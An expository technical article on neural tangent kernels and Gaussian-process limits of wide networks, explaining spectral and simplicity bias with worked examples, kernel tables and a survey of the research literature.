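# Neural tangent kernels, Gaussian-process limits and the order in which networks learn functions

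## Background: what it means to learn one function before another

Spectral bias, or the frequency principle, is the tendency of neural networks to fit the slowly varying part of a target function before the rapidly varying part. Most mathematical explanations of it start from networks with infinitely wide layers, which are simpler to analyze. Before training, such a network is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. During training, its output obeys a linear differential equation built from a fixed function of two inputs, the neural tangent kernel. The kernel's eigenvalues determine how fast the network learns each part of the target. The evidence is mixed on how much of this holds for networks of ordinary size.

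### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. With one hidden layer of m units it is the function

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σⱼ aⱼ · σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to m.

The input x is a list of d numbers. Unit j takes a weighted sum of them, adds a bias bⱼ and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ. The network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of its m units, and m is called the width. A deeper network feeds the outputs of one layer into the next. In this literature σ is usually the ReLU, σ(u) = max(0, u), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

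The weights and biases start out random. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, draw each of them independently from a standard normal distribution, and the factor 1/√m keeps the output from growing with the width. Training then reduces the squared loss over n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), L = (1/2n) · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent does this by repeatedly changing every parameter θ to θ − η·∂L/∂θ, where η is the step size. When η is tiny, the steps closely approximate the continuous motion dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ, where the training time t is the number of steps multiplied by η.

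### Splitting a target into components

If the inputs lie on a circle, a single angle γ describes each one. Any reasonable function of γ is a constant plus a sum of waves cos kγ and sin kγ, where the frequency k is the number of oscillations round the circle. These waves are orthogonal, meaning the product of two different ones averages to zero over the circle, so the mean squared errors in different waves add up. If the target is cos γ + cos 10γ, a network that outputs zero everywhere has a mean squared error of 1, half of it from each wave. A network that has fitted only the first wave has an error of ½, and its graph is a smooth hump without the ripples.

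The residual, which is the network's output minus the target, splits into the same waves. Training learns one component before another if the residual in the first component shrinks to a given fraction of its starting size sooner. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias this way, as a faster decay of the low-frequency coefficients of the error. The definition requires a set of components. Waves are the obvious choice for inputs spread evenly around a circle, but a kernel can supply the components for inputs such as photographs, where no choice is obvious.

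### A worked example with two inputs

A model small enough to solve by hand shows where the order comes from. It has two inputs, A and B, and two parameters:

f(x) = θ₁·φ₁(x) + 0.1·θ₂·φ₂(x).

The function φ₁ equals 1 at both inputs. The function φ₂ equals 1 at A and −1 at B, so it is the rapidly varying one. Let the target be 3 at A and 1 at B, which is 2φ₁ + φ₂, and start both parameters at zero. The residual has a common part r₁ = θ₁ − 2 and a difference part r₂ = 0.1·θ₂ − 1, and the loss is ½(r₁² + r₂²). Gradient descent gives dθ₁/dt = −r₁ and dθ₂/dt = −0.1·r₂, and so

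dr₁/dt = −r₁ and dr₂/dt = −0.01·r₂.

The factor 0.1 enters twice, because it scales both the gradient for θ₂ and the effect of θ₂ on the output. The common part of the error decays as exp(−t) and the difference part as exp(−0.01t). Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, the common part falls to about 5% of its starting size at t = 3, and the difference part does so at t = 300. At t = 3 the model outputs 1.93 at A and 1.87 at B, so the average is nearly right but the difference is almost entirely missing. At t = 300 the outputs are 2.95 and 1.05.

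A kernel packs all this into one object. It is a symmetric function K(x, x′) that measures how far a training step on one input moves the output at the other, and its value is the inner product of the output's parameter gradients at the two inputs. In the example these gradients are (1, 0.1) at A and (1, −0.1) at B, which gives the matrix

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.99 | 1.01 |

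A step on A moves the output at B 98% as far as the output at A, which is why the model is so slow to learn different outputs for them. Multiplying the matrix by a function's values and averaging over the two inputs changes the shape of most functions, but it only rescales φ₁ and φ₂. For φ₁ the result is ½(1.01 + 0.99) = 1 at both inputs. For φ₂ it is ½(1.01 − 0.99) = 0.01 at A and −0.01 at B, which is φ₂ multiplied by 0.01. A function that the averaged kernel only rescales is an eigenfunction, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues here, 1 and 0.01, are the two decay rates.

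For inputs with a probability density p, the average becomes an integral, and Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, define the eigenfunctions by

∫ p(x′) K(x, x′) φ(x′) dx′ = λ φ(x).

Changing the data can therefore change both the components and their speeds, even if the network stays the same. With squared loss and a fixed kernel, Jacot and colleagues show that the residual along each eigenfunction decays as exp(−λt), as in the example. The number of steps a component needs is therefore proportional to 1/λ, and components with λ = 0 never change. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) uses this rule to rank what a network can learn in practice.

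With finite steps of size η, the factor exp(−λt) becomes (1 − ηλ)ⁿ after n steps. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) derives an error formula of the same kind for a simple network on an interval, as an infinite sum over eigenfunctions. In the two-input example with η = 0.1, the common part needs 29 steps to fall to 5% and the difference part needs 2,995. Increasing η can speed up the difference part only to a limited extent, because beyond η = 2 the common part grows at every step instead of shrinking.

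A hundredfold spread in eigenvalues is realistic. On 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues of a very wide network's kernel as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first, which belongs to a nearly constant function, is already about 42 times the second.

### The observation, and why it matters

Across many architectures and datasets, a network's relative error falls first at low frequencies and later at high ones, and the training times often differ by several orders of magnitude. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) credits this finding to two groups that worked independently. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018), from one of these groups, measured how long networks took to learn known sine waves. The squared-error loss does not impose this low-to-high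 order, because it weights all frequencies equally.

The order in which a network learns functions matters for early stopping, which means ending training before the network has fitted its examples completely. Suppose the true value in the two-input example is 2 at both inputs, and the recorded 3 and 1 are noisy measurements. Stopping at t = 3 then gives nearly the right answer, while training until t = 300 reproduces the noise. Jacot and colleagues make this argument in general, because small-eigenvalue directions are typically noisier. Early stopping also resembles ridge regression, a standard statistical remedy that adds a penalty on large functions. *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (2020) compares the two. By its formulas, gradient descent at t = 3 has fitted 95% of the common part and 3% of the difference, while ridge regression with the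 matching penalty of 1/3 fits 75% and 3%.

The argument for stopping early does not always hold. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs mixed with 1,400 randomly labelled images of automobiles. Small, shallow and fixed-feature models got worse at recognising new cats and dogs as they fitted the automobiles. Larger and deeper convolutional networks showed essentially no such decline, and reached their best test error after fitting every random label. In a model they could solve exactly, they also found fixed kernels for which the test error keeps falling until the fit is perfect. So even a strict order of learning is not enough to determine whether late training does harm.

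A large network can fit the same examples with a huge number of different functions. Spectral bias, as a preference for smooth functions, would explain why the network so often learns one that generalises, meaning one that is accurate on new inputs. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent hypothesis that spectral bias is the core principle behind deep learning's success. That seems too strong, because the preference helps only when the target function is also smooth. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that low frequencies dominate in image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, where networks generalise well. Networks generalise poorly on the parity function, which tells whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Its value changes whenever a single bit flips, so its spectrum is concentrated at high frequencies. *On the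 Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) treats the bias as a hindrance in scientific and engineering problems that depend on fine detail.

Learning speed also does not fully explain the behavior of a network trained until its error on the examples is zero. By then the network has fitted both the fast and slow components of the training labels, and its outputs between the examples depend on something other than time.

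### Training time, sample size and probability at initialisation

Phrases like "simple functions first" are used for three different orderings. The one defined above is order in training time, which tracks how the residual shrinks while the examples stay fixed.

To find the order in which components are learned as the number of examples grows, one trains to the end on increasingly large datasets and checks which components the final function gets right on new inputs. Bordelon and colleagues show that for kernel regression the same eigenvalues govern this order. An extra example reduces the error by a larger percentage in a component with a large eigenvalue than in one with a small eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the degree of a component plays the role of frequency. If the sphere is in a high dimension d, about dˡ examples are enough to learn the components of degree below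 l, while those of degree above l remain unlearned.

The order in which functions are learned as training time grows is easy to confuse with the order in which they are learned as examples are added, because both go from low degree to high. Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021) separate the two in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*. If the training time lies between dʲ and dʲ⁺¹ and the number of examples between dˢ and dˢ⁺¹, the fitted function matches the target up to degree j or s, whichever is smaller. The theorem concerns the limit of large d, but d = 100 illustrates it roughly. With 1,000 examples (s = 1) and a training time of 100,000 (j = 2), the training error is close to zero, yet on new inputs the function is still only the best linear fit. With unlimited data, the same training time would have been enough to learn the quadratic part as well. A kernel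 that needs fewer examples can also need more training time. For targets that stay the same under cyclic shifts of the input coordinates, Ghosh and colleagues compare an ordinary kernel with one that has the symmetry built in. The symmetric kernel needs fewer examples by a factor of about d, but it trains more slowly.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues write P(f) for the probability that a randomly initialised network computes the function f. This probability involves no training or data. Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated it in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) by drawing parameters up to ten billion times and counting how often each function of a few bits appeared. The frequent functions were all simple, in the sense that their tables of outputs compress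 well. However, *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) notes that some simple functions are unlikely too.

This ranking applies to whole functions, whereas the other two apply to components of a single target. It also depends on a different kernel. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) emphasizes that the kernel describing a random network typically differs from its tangent kernel, and that the preference for simple functions is not universal. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the low-frequency preference of untrained networks from spectral bias in training. The random ReLU networks sampled in that paper computed low-frequency functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh or sine units, greater depth or larger weights raised the frequency sharply.

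The orders are still connected. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs until they made no errors. When the target was simple, networks that started with large weights, and so with a weaker bias towards simple functions, did significantly worse on the other 64 inputs. The amount of data seems to affect how much gradient descent adds to the bias of the initial distribution. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared trained image classifiers with randomly sampled ones that fit the same examples. The advantage of training generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images.

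### Chronology

The half of the theory that concerns random networks is much older than the half that concerns training. In 1994 Radford Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights tends to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows. He did not compute the covariance of that process, but Williams did so for two kinds of hidden unit later in the 1990s, in *Computing with infinite networks*. Williams also observed that waves are the eigenfunctions of any kernel that depends only on the difference between its inputs, and that a spectrum which decays with frequency damps the high frequencies. That observation already contains much of the later theory, though Williams applied it to prior distributions and not to training.

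In 2018, Lee, Bahri and colleagues and, separately, Matthews, Hron and colleagues extended the Gaussian-process limit to deep networks. In June of that year, Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel, which extended the infinite-width description from the start of training to all of it. The first version of the paper by Rahaman and colleagues, on the order in which networks learn functions, appeared the same month. The kernel provides the main explanation for that order, though the two papers came from different lines of research.

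Joining them took about three years. In 2019, Bietti and Mairal analysed how the tangent kernel's eigenvalues decay. At the end of that year, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that training splits along the kernel's eigenfunctions, and that each eigenvalue determines how fast the corresponding part converges. Basri, Galun and colleagues studied unevenly distributed inputs in 2020, and Luo, Ma and colleagues published a theory of the frequency principle for general deep networks in 2021. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (2026) cites both works and is one of several 2026 papers still extending the theory.

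## The Gaussian-process limit: what a wide network computes before training

### One hidden layer

A network with random weights computes a random function, whose distribution becomes simple as the network gets wider. Suppose we draw all weights and biases of the one-hidden-layer network from the previous section, f(x) = (1/√m) · Σⱼ aⱼ · σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), independently with mean zero, and the output weights aⱼ have variance 1. At a fixed input x, the m terms of the sum are then independent random numbers with the same distribution and mean zero, so by the central limit theorem f(x) approaches a normal distribution as m grows. Dividing by m instead of √m would shrink the output to zero, because the standard deviation of the sum grows only as √m.

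The theorem also covers several inputs at once, which gives Neal's result that the random function becomes a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero, so its covariance determines everything else about it. To find the covariance, multiply out f(x)·f(x′) and average over the random draws. Products of two different units average to zero because their output weights are independent, and the remaining m terms all have the same average. The result is

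K(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x + b) · σ(w·x′ + b)],

where E stands for the average over w and b. This is the NNGP kernel (NNGP is short for neural network Gaussian process). Williams evaluated it for error-function and Gaussian units. The limit requires weights of finite variance. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) notes that weights of infinite variance lead to a different kind of limit, a stable process, in which a few huge weights can dominate the output.

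### Deeper networks

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extend the argument one layer at a time. A unit in the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum over the units of the first, and this sum has the same form as the output above. It therefore becomes a Gaussian process too, and so does the input to every later layer. Let β be the variance of the biases and α the variance of the weights multiplied by the width of the layer they come from. The covariances then follow the recursion

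K₀(x, x′) = β + α · (x·x′)/d,

Kₗ(x, x′) = β + α · E[σ(u) · σ(v)],

where u and v are jointly normal with mean zero, variances Kₗ₋₁(x, x) and Kₗ₋₁(x′, x′), and covariance Kₗ₋₁(x, x′). Only these three numbers pass from one layer to the next, and no randomness remains in the kernel itself.

This derivation lets the layers become infinitely wide one at a time, so the input to each new layer is exactly Gaussian. Matthews, Hron and colleagues let all the widths grow together, at different rates. Physicists had already found the same recursion while studying how signals travel through random networks, as *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

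### The ReLU covariance at three angles

For ReLU units the average has an exact formula, the arc-cosine kernel, which Cho and Saul published in 2009:

Kₗ(x, x′) = β + (α/2π) · √(Kₗ₋₁(x, x) · Kₗ₋₁(x′, x′)) · (sin θ + (π − θ) · cos θ).

Here θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the two inputs in the previous layer. If β = 0, α = 2 and the inputs are scaled so that K₀(x, x) = 1, the variance stays at 1 in every layer, and the covariance after one hidden layer is (sin θ + (π − θ) · cos θ)/π.

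For identical inputs (0°) this gives 1. At 90° it gives 1/π, or about 0.32. The recursion confirms this value, because u and v are then independent, max(0, u) has an average of 1/√(2π), and twice the square of that is 1/π. At 180° the covariance is 0. Without biases, a ReLU unit that is active at x is switched off at −x, so the product of its two outputs is always zero. Feeding the results back into the formula gives the deeper layers:

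| Hidden layers | 0° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Each layer makes the outputs at different inputs more alike. According to Lee and colleagues, the correlation between a ReLU network's outputs at any two inputs approaches 1 as depth grows, whatever the values of α and β.

### From the covariance to typical functions

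The eigenfunctions φᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of the NNGP kernel show what a typical random function looks like. A draw from the Gaussian process has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ √λᵢ · gᵢ · φᵢ(x),

where the gᵢ are independent standard normal numbers. The variance of each component is therefore its eigenvalue.

Every function on four inputs spaced evenly round a circle, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, is a combination of a constant, two waves of frequency 1 and an alternating pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1). With one hidden layer, the constant has eigenvalue (1 + 0.32 + 0 + 0.32)/4 = 0.41, each frequency-1 wave has (1 − 0)/4 = 0.25, and the alternating pattern has (1 − 0.32 + 0 − 0.32)/4 = 0.09. So a typical random function on these inputs is mostly smooth. On the whole circle, the ReLU eigenvalues also fall as the frequency grows.

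Increasing the depth to three hidden layers raises the constant's share to 0.68 and lowers each wave's share to 0.13 and the alternating pattern's to 0.07. The function is therefore flatter overall, but the small part that still varies is rougher, because the alternating pattern now has 56% of the variance of a frequency-1 wave, up from 36%.

### What the limit describes

The Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so it can serve as the prior in Bayesian inference, which keeps only the functions that agree with the data. If we measure a value of 1 at one input in the one-layer example, the average of the remaining functions is 0.32 at 90° from that input and 0 on the opposite side. For n examples with targets y and noise variance s², the average prediction at a new input is k·(K + s²I)⁻¹·y, where K is the kernel matrix of the examples, I is the identity matrix and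 k lists the covariances between the new input and the examples.

In 2017, Lee and colleagues compared such predictions with those of trained, fully connected networks. With 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best ReLU Gaussian process classified 55.7% of the test images correctly and the best trained ReLU network 53.1%. On MNIST the two were almost equally accurate. As the trained networks became wider, their accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process.

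The limit also describes gradient descent on the output layer alone. If w and b stay fixed, the gradient of the output with respect to aⱼ is σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)/√m. The inner product of these gradients at two inputs is the average of σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)·σ(wⱼ·x′ + bⱼ) over the m units, which approaches the NNGP kernel as m grows. When only the output layer is trained, the network therefore first learns the components that have the largest variance at random initialization.

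If training also changes the hidden layers, their gradients add further terms, and the sum is the neural tangent kernel. Its eigenvalues can be in different proportions from those of the NNGP kernel, so the NNGP kernel alone does not determine the order of learning. Yang and Salman, in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, found that complex components usually account for a larger share of the total in the tangent kernel than in the NNGP kernel. When they trained networks on polynomials of various degrees, training just the output layer was meaningfully better than training every layer only if the target was constant.

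### Random functions on the Boolean cube

Yang and Salman used their spectral calculations to test whether random networks favour simple functions in general. They worked on the Boolean cube, the set of all strings of d entries, each +1 or −1. When the inputs are uniformly distributed, the eigenfunctions are the products of subsets of the entries, and the degree of a product is the number of entries in it. Degree plays the role of frequency and ranges from 0 for the constant function to d for the parity function. All products of degree k have the same eigenvalue, μₖ.

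Their Theorem 4.1 covers every fully connected network, whatever its activation function, depth or weight variance, and holds for both the NNGP kernel and the tangent kernel:

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

A random walk explains both the ordering and the split between even and odd degrees. On the cube, either kernel is a sum of powers of the overlap c = x·x′/d with nonnegative coefficients. In a walk of r steps, each step flips one randomly chosen entry. The contribution of cʳ to the eigenvalue of a given product is proportional to the probability that the walk ends with exactly the entries of that product flipped. The number of flipped entries at the end has the same parity as r, and any particular endpoint is at least as likely as one with two more entries flipped.

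The theorem is weak because it does not compare even degrees with odd ones and allows all the eigenvalues in a chain to be equal. Both limitations matter for networks with units that use the error function, erf, a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, much like tanh. Without biases, an erf network computes only odd functions, whose output changes sign when every input entry does. All its eigenvalues of even degree are therefore zero, and the constant function, the simplest of all, never appears.

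Weight variance and depth determine how equal the odd eigenvalues are. Yang and Salman sampled 10,000 random networks on seven-bit inputs, each with two hidden layers of 40 units, and rounded the outputs to two values. With ReLU units, more than 10% of the networks computed the same function. With erf units and α = 4, no two networks did. The eigenvalues explain this difference. For the ReLU network with α = β = 2, the constant function has more than 80% of the variance. An erf network without biases has most of its variance in the seven products of degree 1, and larger weights spread the variance more evenly.

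The extreme case is an erf network with 32 layers, α = 4 and no biases, where all the odd eigenvalues are equal. The random function is then white noise, with independent values at different inputs, except that opposite inputs must have opposite values. The 128 inputs form 64 opposite pairs, so after rounding, each of the 2⁶⁴ possible odd functions is equally likely, however simple or complex it is.

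The layer-by-layer recursion shows how this happens. Lee and colleagues describe two phases for tanh networks, and *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) maps the critical line between them. In the ordered phase, the biases dominate and different inputs become more alike with every layer. In the chaotic phase, the weights dominate and even similar inputs drift apart until their correlation reaches a fixed value below 1. Without biases this value is 0, so the Gaussian process becomes white noise. ReLU networks have no chaotic phase because their correlations always approach 1.

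### Do random networks favour simple functions?

Valle-Pérez and colleagues had made the general claim that Yang and Salman were testing. Their argument comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity C(f) of a function by the length of its shortest description. For a broad class of maps from parameters to functions, the probability of drawing f satisfies

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·C(f) + b),

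where a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. Since true complexity is uncomputable, they estimated it by compression. The bound only limits how likely complex functions can be. It does not prove that simple ones are likely, as the paper acknowledges, so the evidence for a bias came from sampling. From their sampled seven-bit ReLU networks, they extrapolated that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude, and they called this bias the fundamental reason why deep networks generalise.

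When Yang and Salman repeated their sampling with inputs coded as 0 and 1, as Valle-Pérez and colleagues had done, instead of −1 and +1, they got the same contrast between ReLU and erf networks. The coding could have mattered, because switching to 0 and 1 amounts to adding a bias and shrinking the input weights, which should favour low degrees. The claim is therefore well supported for ReLU networks but false for networks in general.

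Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used this dependence on weight size as an experimental tool in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of the seven-bit tanh study described earlier. They also showed how the number of complex functions can outweigh a strong bias towards simple ones. The number of functions of complexity C grows roughly as 2^C. With a weight standard deviation of 1, P(f) falls at about the same rate, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, by the paper's estimate, but complex functions are so numerous that a random draw almost always produces one. Whether a network "favours simple functions" therefore depends on whether one compares single functions or whole levels of complexity.

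The same study found that larger initial weights and more layers made tanh networks less accurate on new images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. This alone does not prove the prior is responsible, since larger weights also change training. A second test on the seven-bit task is more convincing. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probability of each complexity level in random networks by an estimate of how well functions at that level fit the data. The result closely predicted the complexity of the learned functions at both weight sizes.

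A stronger claim is that training behaves almost like random sampling. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training a ReLU network with two hidden layers a million times, from different random starts, to tell odd digits from even ones. Each run used the same 10,000 MNIST images and stopped when the network made no training errors. They recorded each trained network's answers on 100 test images and compared them with a million draws from the Gaussian process, given the same training data. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. A few dozen of them accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two methods' probabilities for a given set usually agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture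 is the main source of the bias and that gradient descent has a secondary effect.

The agreement is impressive but narrow. Both methods classified about 98 of the 100 images correctly, and errors on different images were nearly independent, so the result mainly means that the same few images were hard for both. It also concerns only the end of training, so it is not evidence about which functions a network passes through earlier. The tangent kernel matched the trained networks less well. Functions that appeared in draws based on it accounted for only 65.8% of the trained networks' probability, and Mingard and colleagues suspected that its assumption of infinitely small training steps was responsible.

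*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) makes the comparison without a Gaussian process, by drawing random networks and keeping only those that fit every training example. It points out that the simplicity bias can make such a fit less likely. A function chosen by coin flips fits n two-class examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and random networks that lean towards constant answers can have a lower probability of fitting them when n is small.

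Teney and colleagues accept that architecture matters more than gradient descent, but argue that an architecture can favour any level of complexity. In their random networks, residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed the functions towards low frequencies with every activation function they tried. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as transformers do, raised the frequency. Width made no difference, as expected near an infinite-width limit. They also built a network with no preference among frequencies by fixing its input weights so that each unit computes one wave. Gradient descent can train this network, but the result is practically useless on new inputs.

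To test whether these preferences survive training, Teney and colleagues trained networks on addition of integers modulo 10, 7 or 4. A smaller modulus makes the target vary more rapidly. ReLU networks fitted the training examples in all three versions but generalised only for modulo 10. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units generalised on all three after the researchers tuned a factor that scales the input to each unit, and the more rapidly varying targets needed larger factors. Other activation functions failed at every setting, so matching the complexity of the target is not sufficient for generalisation.

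The starting function seems to matter less than the architecture. When Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture biased towards simple ones, the trained network did not compute a complex function. Their experiments mostly used small networks, and they do not establish how the biases of the architecture combine with those of gradient descent.

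## The tangent-kernel limit: how a wide network changes during training

### From weights to outputs

Gradient descent changes a network's weights, but the order of learning concerns its outputs. The chain rule connects the two. Under continuous gradient descent on the squared loss, each parameter moves according to

dθₚ/dt = −∂L/∂θₚ = −(1/n) · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₚ.

The output at an input x changes only because the parameters change, so

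df(x)/dt = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · dθₚ/dt.

Putting the first equation into the second and collecting the derivatives gives

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) · Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ.

Θ is the neural tangent kernel, the same inner product of gradients as in the two-input example, and is distinct from the NNGP kernel K. Each training example changes the output at x in proportion to its own error and to the kernel between its input and x. If r is the vector of residuals at the n training inputs and Θ also stands for the n × n matrix of kernel values between those inputs, the equation becomes dr/dt = −(1/n) · Θr.

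This equation is exact for any differentiable model of any size, but it is hard to use because the gradients depend on the current parameters, so Θ changes as the network trains. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the equation in three lines and says the kernel "looks hopeless to work with". The kernel becomes manageable when the network is very wide.

### The kernel of one hidden layer

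Take the one-hidden-layer network without biases, f(x) = (1/√m) · Σⱼ aⱼ · σ(wⱼ·x). The derivative with respect to aⱼ is σ(wⱼ·x)/√m. The derivative with respect to the vector wⱼ is aⱼ · σ′(wⱼ·x) · x/√m, and for ReLU units σ′ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The kernel therefore has one part for each layer:

Θ(x, x′) = (1/m) · Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x) · σ(wⱼ·x′) + (x·x′) · (1/m) · Σⱼ aⱼ² · σ′(wⱼ·x) · σ′(wⱼ·x′).

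The output weights contribute the first term, which approaches the NNGP kernel as m grows. The hidden weights contribute the second term, which includes only the units active at both inputs. Trainable biases would replace x·x′ in the second term with x·x′ + 1.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gives the wide limit of both terms for ReLU units. For two inputs x and x′ on the unit circle at an angle γ, and with the ReLU normalisation used earlier (α = 2, β = 0), the output layer's part is the ReLU covariance from the previous section and the hidden layer's part is (π − γ) · cos γ/π. The factor π − γ appears because a unit is active at x if its weight vector points within 90° of x, and the half-circles of such directions for x and x′ overlap in a fraction (π − γ)/2π of all directions.

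| Angle | Output layer | Hidden layer | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 45° | 0.76 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 135° | 0.05 | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For inputs 45° apart, the tangent kernel is 64% of its value at 0°, while the output layer's contribution is 76% of its own. A training step on one input therefore has a more local effect when the hidden weights train too.

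For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues give a recursion that runs alongside the one for the NNGP kernel:

Θₗ(x, x′) = Kₗ(x, x′) + α · Θₗ₋₁(x, x′) · E[σ′(u) · σ′(v)], starting from Θ₀ = K₀.

Here u and v are the same pair of normal variables as in the NNGP recursion. The term Kₗ comes from the last layer's weights, and the product comes from the earlier layers. With the ReLU normalisation above, every layer adds 1 to the kernel at identical inputs, so Θ(x, x) is 4 for a network with three hidden layers.

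### Why the kernel becomes fixed

At initialisation, both terms of the one-hidden-layer kernel are averages over m independent units, so by the law of large numbers they approach their expected values as m grows, with random deviations of order 1/√m. Jacot and colleagues prove that the kernel has a nonrandom limit at any depth when the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another. The limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variances of the initial parameters. They plotted the kernel on the circle for ten random initialisations. The kernels varied much less at width 10,000 than at width 500, although the average kernel was very similar at both widths.

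The kernel stays nearly the same while the network learns, and a rough estimate for m = 10,000 shows why. The derivative of the output with respect to one weight is of order 1/√m = 0.01, so a weight of initial size about 1 moves by about 0.01 during training. That movement changes the output by about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Gradient descent moves the weights in directions that make these effects add up, so 10,000 of them change the output by about 1. But the kernel is an average over units that have each changed by about 1%, so it changes by about 1% at most.

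Jacot and colleagues prove that, over any fixed training period, the kernel of an increasingly wide network stays at its initial limit, provided that the residual, added up over the period, remains bounded. Squared loss guarantees this because the residual only shrinks. The proof assumes an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU, but they doubt that the assumption is necessary. In their experiments, which used ReLU, the kernel at width 500 had visibly grown after 200 steps, while the kernel at width 10,000 was almost unchanged.

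By the same count, each hidden unit responds to an input almost exactly as it did before training, so the network forms no new representation of its inputs. The hidden weights still contribute to learning through their share of the kernel, because their many tiny changes add up at the output.

The limit extends well beyond fully connected networks. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), it exists for every network whose training can be written as a Tensor Program, Greg Yang's formal language for computations with large random matrices. The paper studies a model whose input dimension grows with its width, which puts it outside this class, and describes a case where apparently no scaling leads to the limit.

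### Solving the equation one component at a time

With Θ fixed, dr/dt = −(1/n) · Θr is a linear equation with constant coefficients. The matrix is symmetric, so the residual splits into orthogonal eigenvectors, r = Σᵢ cᵢφᵢ, where (1/n) · Θφᵢ = λᵢφᵢ. Substituting this into the equation leaves a separate equation for each coefficient,

dcᵢ/dt = −λᵢcᵢ, and so cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) · exp(−λᵢt).

This is the exponential decay stated in the background section, and each component decays independently of the others. With finite steps of size η, component i is again multiplied by (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ after t steps, so the largest eigenvalue limits the step size for all components.

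Jacot and colleagues tested the rule on the 512 MNIST digits for which they had computed the kernel's eigenvalues. They chose the target so that the initial residual consisted only of the second eigenfunction. In the infinite-width limit, this component should decay exponentially and no others should appear. Networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 came progressively closer to this behavior. The narrower networks also learned faster than predicted, which Jacot and colleagues attribute to the growth of the networks' kernels during training.

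The derivation proves that components with large eigenvalues decay first, whatever their frequency. In the two-input example, moving the factor 0.1 from the rapidly varying function to the constant one gives f(x) = 0.1·θ₁·φ₁(x) + θ₂·φ₂(x). This swaps the eigenvalues, so the model now learns the difference between the inputs a hundred times faster than their average, and every step of the derivation still holds. To prove a bias towards low frequencies, one must also show that the large eigenvalues of a network's kernel belong to slowly varying eigenfunctions. Whether they do depends on the architecture and on how the inputs are distributed.

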